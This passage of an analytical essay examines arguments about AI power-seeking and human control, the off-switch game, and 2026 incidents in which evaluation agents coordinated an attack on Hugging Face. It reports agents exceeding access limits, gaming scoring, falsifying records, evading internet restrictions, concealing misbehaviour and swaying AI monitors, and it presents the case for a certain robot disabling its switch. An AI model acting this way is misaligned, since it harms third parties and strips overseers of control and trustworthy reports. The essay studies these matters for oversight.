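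This check would fail if the system systematically underestimated the harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a system, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors across different questions, and nothing in the training would encourage them. If a harmful plan needed 20 false answers, and each arose independently with a probability of one in ten, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10 to the power 20. The chance could be far higher if the errors had a common cause. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that narrow training can change a model's answers to a wide range of questions at once. Scientist AI's training would be different, so it might avoid this, but only experiments could show whether it does.

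Nobody has built the full system yet. The 2026 paper specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve but gives no method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as resting on assumptions and says that it does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. A critic in *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* expects the proposal to have the same alignment failures as agents.

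A working Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that a user could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. An ordinary program could repeat these steps without human help. The combined system would then use the same concepts to choose and carry out actions toward a goal.

A defender of the sufficiency claim could therefore say that people would not leave such a machine without goals for long. The claim depends on this unstated premise, which is quite plausible because AI companies are already competing to build agents. However, the premise is a prediction about what companies, governments and criminals will do. If it is right, the danger comes partly from their decisions, which laws and security measures can influence even after replication succeeds.

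### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that an intelligent machine would not naturally want power. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, they say that evolution gave people a survival instinct, which leads to an impulse to dominate, whereas AI did not evolve. Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world* quotes them as saying that intelligence supplies "merely the means" to achieve a goal. According to Business Insider, LeCun later told the Financial Times that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, even among humans.

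In a passage reproduced in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" and that people who fear a takeover are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto machines.

People who do fear a takeover mostly agree that goals and intelligence are separate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He sees this as a reason for concern rather than reassurance, because intelligence doesn't bring kindness any more than it brings a desire to dominate, and a brilliant machine might care only about making bottles.

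The thesis is plausible as a claim about which combinations are possible, but it doesn't establish which are likely. Developers don't choose goals at random. AI systems may also have human drives even though they didn't evolve. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human writing may learn to imitate self-preservation.

The main argument for expecting a struggle over power does not depend on any such instinct. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed it along these lines:

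1. An AI agent has some goal and can compare plans for achieving it.
2. For nearly any goal, an agent is more likely to succeed if it has more resources and if nobody shuts it down.
3. An agent that is good at planning will find plans that secure these advantages, and will prefer them unless something counts against them.
4. *(Hidden)* Nothing in the agent's goal, training or surroundings counts against them strongly enough.
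5. Therefore the agent will try to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

In an interview reproduced by Parlons Futur, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that a robot sent to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to preserve itself even if nobody programmed one in.

Suppose an agent has to prove a theorem by Friday. It has a 60 per cent chance of success with its own computers, and an 80 per cent chance if it takes over somebody else's. If it scores 1 point for the proof and nothing else counts, it will score better on average by taking them. If the designer subtracts 0.3 points for using computers without permission, taking them gives an average score of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the agent does better without them.

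This is essentially LeCun's answer to Russell. LeCun thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. The example supports him, but it also shows how such a safeguard can fail. If the stolen computers would raise the chance of success to 95 per cent, taking them is worth 0.65 and the penalty is too small. The safeguard will also fail if the agent finds a harmful shortcut that the designer never thought to penalise. GPT-5.6 Sol used strategies that its tasks had disallowed, so stating a rule is not always enough.

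Russell overstates his case when he says that LeCun's view is "mathematically false". An agent can have a reason to seek power without that reason being sufficient. A robot fetching coffee may well spill it if it fights its owner, and an agent with a small task and little time may gain nothing from acquiring more resources. Many AI systems also don't compare long-term plans. Russell's argument is strongest for capable agents with ambitious, long-running goals. It gives a good reason to be careful about building those agents, but not to expect every intelligent machine to seek power.

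### Calling it faulty programming

Several writers who deny that machines can understand anything conclude that machines cannot have purposes either. The software architect Brendan Dixon makes this case in *Fearing the Terminator*, an article for Mind Matters. Language models process pieces of words, such as "thera" and "pist", which have no meaning on their own. Training places pieces near one another if they often occur in similar contexts. According to Dixon, a model can therefore place "dog" near "cat" without knowing anything about either animal, and without meaning there is no reasoning and no mind. In a companion article, he adds that only a self can have a goal.

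On this view, a machine that does harm is simply badly made. In Mind Matters' *Computer Prof*, the computer engineer Robert Marks applies this view to HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He says that HAL killed because of "faulty AI programming", since people had programmed it to put the mission above the astronauts' lives, and not because it became conscious or decided to take over.

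Dixon's point about pieces of words is weak, because the letters in this sentence have no meaning on their own either. But his conclusion may be right for other reasons, such as Searle's. This position also has advantages, because it makes clear that people are responsible and discourages them from treating a faulty product as an enemy with a plan.

But it doesn't make the product any safer. An astronaut locked out of the ship is in the same position whether HAL wanted him dead or merely ran a program that ranked the mission above his life. If "goal" is the wrong word for a machine, the argument about resources still works with "objective", as in the theorem example, because it requires only that the system select actions that score well.

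The label can also mislead people about how to fix a fault. In Morris's program, someone could find the instruction that installed extra copies and change it. Dixon accepts that engineers cannot identify which parameters led a language model to a particular output. They may have to retrain the model and test it again, without knowing whether they have removed the fault or only made it harder to detect.

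All three writers firmly deny that machines can think, but they believe AI can be dangerous and so reject the necessity claim. Marks says that anyone who hands a potentially dangerous operation over to AI is "really stupid". Dixon considers the abuse of AI a serious risk. First Things' *AI Doesn’t Know What It’s Doing* predicts that AI will never become conscious or take over, but warns that programming errors, hackers or unforeseen situations could cause a disaster if AI systems run power grids or make military decisions without people in the loop. The essay's claim that language models were losing steam looks doubtful after the latest ARC-AGI-3 results, but its warning doesn't depend on that claim, since a system can cut off the electricity without understanding anything.

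### What concept formation changes

Concept formation still affects how much danger a machine poses, partly because it widens the range of plans the machine can find. The program that ran Wiener's bottle factory could do harm only by making too many bottles. An agent with the same objective that also had concepts of credit, advertising and contract law might borrow money for more glass, or persuade the owner that demand was about to recover. Increasing the kinds of action available from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible three-step plans from 1,000 to 8,000, so people guarding against harmful plans have more possibilities to consider.

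Wiener saw a similar problem in slavery, which he thought was self-contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help him and also completely obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Bruiger (2018) makes the same point about machines in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* He doubts that a tool could have all the abilities people want from general intelligence without becoming autonomous and escaping their control. Scientist AI is an attempt to separate understanding from autonomy, and its success would show that Bruiger was too pessimistic.

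Sharing people's concepts can also make a machine safer, because it helps the machine work out what people mean. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on her computer. An agent that can tell files apart only by size and age may delete 20 years of family photographs. One that has a concept of a keepsake can tell that she would not want this. Similarly, Claude might have refused to help the spies if it had been able to connect the innocent-looking tasks and recognise the attack.

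An AI can understand what people want and still not do it, just as a swindler understands his victims and still cheats them. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its misbehaviour, which suggests that it could, at least in some cases, represent what its testers would object to and that it used this to hide the evidence. Shared concepts therefore reduce the danger of misunderstanding, but they may increase the danger of deception in a system with a bad objective.

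An AI with unfamiliar concepts could be more dangerous than one with human-like concepts. Wiener expected disasters wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose and communicate about it incompletely. A person who gives a machine an instruction relies on it to divide up the world roughly as she does. If it doesn't, she may not find out until the difference matters. The software that identified cats by a single lit pixel would have passed any test that used similar photographs, but failed on a photograph of a cat in a dark corner.

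This is an argument, not an experimental result, but today's models give it some support. They reproduce many human categories but often differ from people in which members they treat as typical. Unfamiliar concepts are also harder to monitor. Anthropic's Jacobian lens can find a concept only if it corresponds to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so an auditor using it could miss a concept that no human language has a word for. A model that separated harmful from harmless requests slightly differently from people would pass every test that included only cases where their classifications match.

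## What human control requires and how it held in 2026

When a model passes all its tests and then does something harmful, the people who tested it have failed to foresee its behaviour. They may still be in control of it, because they might notice what it is doing and switch it off. Human control consists of five abilities, and people can have some of them without the others:

- *Setting aims*: people decide what the system works towards.
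- *Foreseeing*: they know roughly what it will do before they run it.
- *Observing*: they can find out what it is doing while it runs.
- *Stopping in time*: they can halt it before it does serious harm.
- *Correcting*: they can repair the damage and change the system so that it does not do the same thing again.

A gardener who sets a sprinkler to run every evening and then goes away for two weeks has set its purpose and can predict what it will do. If a pipe bursts on the first night, turning off a tap would stop the flood, but she can't observe the garden, so the water runs until she returns.

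One ability can partly make up for another. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can predict what every program will do, but engineers who watch a system closely and can stop it quickly may not need to predict everything. The programming argument mainly supports the first of the five abilities.

These abilities belong to whoever runs a system. *Society's control* is everyone else's ability to decide, through laws, regulators, courts and customers, which systems companies build and how they use them. A company could have perfect control over a system that nearly everyone else wants switched off, and a parliament could ban a kind of system that the operators can't control.

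### Wiener on speed and information

In his 1960 article, Wiener argued that people can lose control of a machine even if they keep the right to stop it and a working switch. A driver may see a wall and brake too late because people react slowly. The owner of the bottle factory has plenty of time to stop the machine but gets no warning that he should. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the charm to stop the broom.

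The driver, the owner and the apprentice all fail to meet the same condition:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

Suppose an agent needs 40 minutes to copy a company's customer records. An alarm goes off after 5 minutes, an engineer takes 20 minutes to decide what to do, and cutting off the agent takes another 5, so she stops it with 10 minutes to spare. If a later agent works four times as fast, it finishes in 10 minutes, and she is too late even though she and the alarm perform as well as before. Being able to cut off the agent faster doesn't help if the alarm never goes off.

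Wiener called human action "a feedback action". A cyclist stays upright by feeling the bicycle lean and correcting it, not by planning every movement beforehand. People who supervise a machine likewise need a flow of information they can understand about what it is doing. Wiener thought automation made this harder because designers and operators no longer have in mind many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Interpretability is an attempt to restore some of that knowledge.

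People who are too slow to intervene themselves can install fast safeguards, such as the one that automatically paused trading during the flash crash. A safeguard responds only to conditions its designer specified, so it works when someone has foreseen the kind of trouble that might arise. People still have to notice unforeseen problems themselves.

### The off-switch game

A person who notices trouble in time also needs a working off switch. In 1951 Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

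In their game, a robot is considering some action. Its objective is to do what is best for a particular human, but it is not certain how much the action is worth to her. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It acts at once, without giving her a chance to stop it.
2. It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It defers, which means that it tells her what it plans to do and waits. She then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

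Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to her, and a probability of 0.4 that it is worth −20. She knows which is true and always decides correctly. The average results are:

acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching off = 0

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human allows the action only when it is good, so her decision gives the robot information it lacks. A switch tripped at random, say by lightning, would give it no such information. If that happened half the time, waiting would be worth −1 on average, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

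Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring to the human than by choosing an alternative. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot's objective and its uncertainty together give it a reason to respect its off switch, without a separate instruction to do so.

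The result changes if the robot is certain and the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is sure that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while acting is worth 10, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch.

| What the robot believes | The human's decisions | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60%) or −20 (40%) | Always right | −2 | 0 | 6 |
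| +10 (60%) or −20 (40%) | Wrong one time in ten | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Certainly +10 | Always right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certainly +10 | Wrong one time in ten | 10 | 0 | 9 |

In this example, deferring to the human remains worthwhile for the uncertain robot until she makes the wrong decision about 43 per cent of the time.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with a formula for the probability that she lets the robot go ahead:

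probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

*U* is what the action is worth to her, and β measures how erratic she is. If β is 10, she allows the +10 action about 73 per cent of the time and the −20 action about 12 per cent. Deferring to her is then worth about 3.4, still more than the alternatives.

A robot that ignores a mistaken human is sometimes the better design. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain will also ignore a competent adult, so their off-switch game supports building machines that are uncertain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

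However, a robot that is too unsure of what people want will keep asking and become too inefficient to be useful, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this inefficiency grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. A company that sells agents to save people time will therefore be tempted to make them more confident.

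The results also assume that the game has a single decision, that asking the human has no downside, that she knows what the robot proposes to do, and that her decision is the robot's only source of further information. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, get the information, and then decide for itself. The most important assumption is that the robot's objective is whatever is good for the human. When she reaches for the switch, an agent whose objective is a high test score learns nothing relevant except that it may be about to lose points.

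In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old operating system or a new one, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has code that works on only one of the two systems, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

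| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **She has the old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **She has the new system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she should refuse when she has the old system, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree when she has the new one, where it is worth +2. The average over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-system code without asking and waits only when it has new-system code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best policy for both of them has the assistant bypass her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same aim.

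If either the human or the assistant could tell the other everything, the one who knew more could decide. But Garber and colleagues show that a little communication, or a little more information for the human, can make the assistant defer less often. This matters in practice because agents often know far more about what they are doing than the people who supervise them do.

### Control of a normal technology

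In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They don't think people need a new theory of machine obedience to do so.

Part of their case is that a system's capability, meaning what it can do when given a task, is different from its power, meaning how far it can change the world around it. A crude program connected to a missile launcher has far more power than a brilliant chess program. People can therefore limit a system's power without making it less capable. They can restrict what it can reach, monitor and audit it, require approval for risky steps, and install automatic cut-outs. Banks already apply most of these controls to their staff without first finding out whether each person is trustworthy.

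They also expect events to move slowly enough for people to adapt. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan says that 40 per cent of American adults might be using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He predicts that most work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He thinks there is work to do on catastrophic risks "but we're on track".

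The legal journal Jotwell sums up the idea as control "through normal order". The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that it is "deeply wrong" to regard AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It adds that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, since they may be gradual only at first. Another critique, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, objects to Narayanan's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what work they would move to if machines replaced brains too.

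Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is reassuring only if a system's power stays within the limits people set. They are right that a capable system with no access to anything can do little harm, but a capable agent might find a way to give itself more access without permission. Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from an accident in a developer's own laboratory, where the newest models may run long before they have any customers. Both an unauthorized gain in access and a laboratory accident happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

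### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

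METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did instead. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. About 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

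The objective was part of the problem. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already found the right flag by a shortcut. But they had read that the scoring software would also check how they found it, so they looked for a way to deceive the software. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

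METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI emphasizes their search for solutions online. Both accounts describe specification gaming. OpenAI also found that its training had encouraged this behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely later.

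Fortune (2026) quotes a milder view from Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do. That may well be true, but METR found that the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in largely to help the other agents.

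In the off-switch game, an uncertain machine waits for a human who knows what she wants. One agent was also uncertain and paused, as a designer would hope, recognising that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. But no human was there to answer it, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline of six minutes.

### Where the time went

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

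| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI finds signs of a serious break-in and takes the affected service offline. |
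| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents have internet access and a message board again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the attack affected its own data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. |
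| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and begins to contain them. |

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack partly by luck. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

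OpenAI understood what had happened nine days after the attack began and 55 days after the first sighting in May. Within hours, its staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled the places where the agents left messages. Hugging Face had ended the attack on itself a week earlier.

This looks more like Wiener's bottle factory than his car. The attack lasted about three days, long enough for a person to act, and most of the delay came before anyone who could stop the agents understood what they were doing. Speed still mattered, because the agents worked faster than people could follow. They posted roughly 14,000 messages and files a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 39 hours to review one day's worth.

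Wiener wrote mostly about people who lack information, but some of OpenAI's staff had it. One team had seen the message board in May, and the staff on call knew in June that agents were using one and decided not to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* is therefore not quite right to report that the agents hacked through several systems for two months without anyone realising. OpenAI says that the message board's significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. Observation gives people control only if what one person sees reaches somebody who understands it and has the authority to act.

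OpenAI says that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", so it is spending more on models that read what agents write as they reason. There is some evidence that automated monitoring can work. When OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the attack, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

METR's researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that these models were "very credulous" and that the agents' reasoning often swayed them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified. METR found only small-scale tests of such falsification, apparently meant to fool the scoring software rather than people. Even so, a record that an agent can alter is a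 poor basis for supervising it.

Correcting the agents was harder than stopping them. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found new ones. Shutdowns worked each time, but only on the systems OpenAI knew about. By 23 July its staff reported shutting down everything that used the research model or its close relatives, then on 29 July they found one more version and shut that down too.

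### Other incidents and the pauses that followed

The July attack was unusually large, but agents had acted against instructions before. A METR report published in May documented 44 incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some of these incidents, agents invented results, escaped from test environments and tried to hide what they had done.

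On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that two Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during security tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured. Anil Seth told the BBC that, in this case, the systems had done what people told them to do. He had a point, since people had told the models to attack something, but they had not meant the models to attack those organisations. The disclosure came about three months or more after the earliest tests.

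The UK's AI Security Institute found similar conduct in a simulation, where nobody outside could be hurt. An early version of GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that other people would install, although its task did not call for this and the targets were off limits. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was thus more likely to do this under the same conditions. OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off for the test, so the figures don't show how often the public version would do it.

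Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of reinforcement learning, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external security evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

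In September, OpenAI paused work again, this time halting other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

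### Misconfiguration or loss of control

Someone who holds the programming argument can describe this as human error followed by human control. People set impossible exercises, turned off safeguards and left a path to the internet. When they found out what had happened, they shut down the models and held back others. OpenAI describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and a test it designed after the attack supports that description. In the test, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

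Other people describe the incident as one in which machines did something nobody asked for and their makers found out too late. One of the three investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and thinks it might be the last. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to regard the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI itself has used the phrase "warning shot" and says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

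Much of this disagreement is about which of the five abilities to look at. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their models in 2026, but no evidence that either company could observe them well, and OpenAI's pause came after the damage to Hugging Face. Better containment would solve only part of the problem, because the misconfiguration explains why the agents were able to get out but not why some 700 of them joined an attack that they described in their own reasoning as out of bounds.

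The first story is also less comforting than it sounds, because engineers will always misconfigure things, and a safety case that depends on their never doing so again is weak. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it now recommends several independent barriers so that one mistake is not enough to cause a failure. These are ordinary security measures of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. If the barriers work, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the remedy, even though their distinction between capability and power gave little protection in July.

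OpenAI regained control of the agents within days of understanding the problem, and nothing like Wiener's drowning apprentice happened. The second story therefore goes too far if it suggests that the agents could not be brought back under control.

The September incident is a little evidence of what OpenAI had learned. An agent got past its restrictions again, so OpenAI had not fully corrected the fault. But OpenAI stopped the affected training run and had published an account by 25 September, five days after the event. In the summer, 55 days passed between the first sighting and OpenAI's discovery of the attack. One case is too few to establish a trend, and the next agent may be better at hiding.

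### Who gets to see and who gets to stop

No one outside OpenAI, including Hugging Face, had a say in how it tested its models. OpenAI decided which questions METR and Redwood could investigate, which dates they could cover and which non-public details they could publish. Their remit did not include judging whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were any good. METR says that OpenAI was very forthcoming, and that METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its wording decisions.

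American companies did not have to report such incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, told The Indian Express that he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting is voluntary. He is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act and has asked to sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. The two bills would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Europe has reporting rules, but they may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

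Narayanan argues in his slides that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in governments or companies and make society less resilient. A government with a switch for every large model could use it against a newspaper's research tool as well as a rogue agent, so his worry applies to a badly drafted kill-switch law. It applies much less to a duty to report, which gives outsiders information without letting anyone switch anything off. A shutdown law would also need such a duty. In July 2026, a regulator with full authority to stop OpenAI's agents would have had no reason to do so until Hugging Face announced the attack, three days after it ended.
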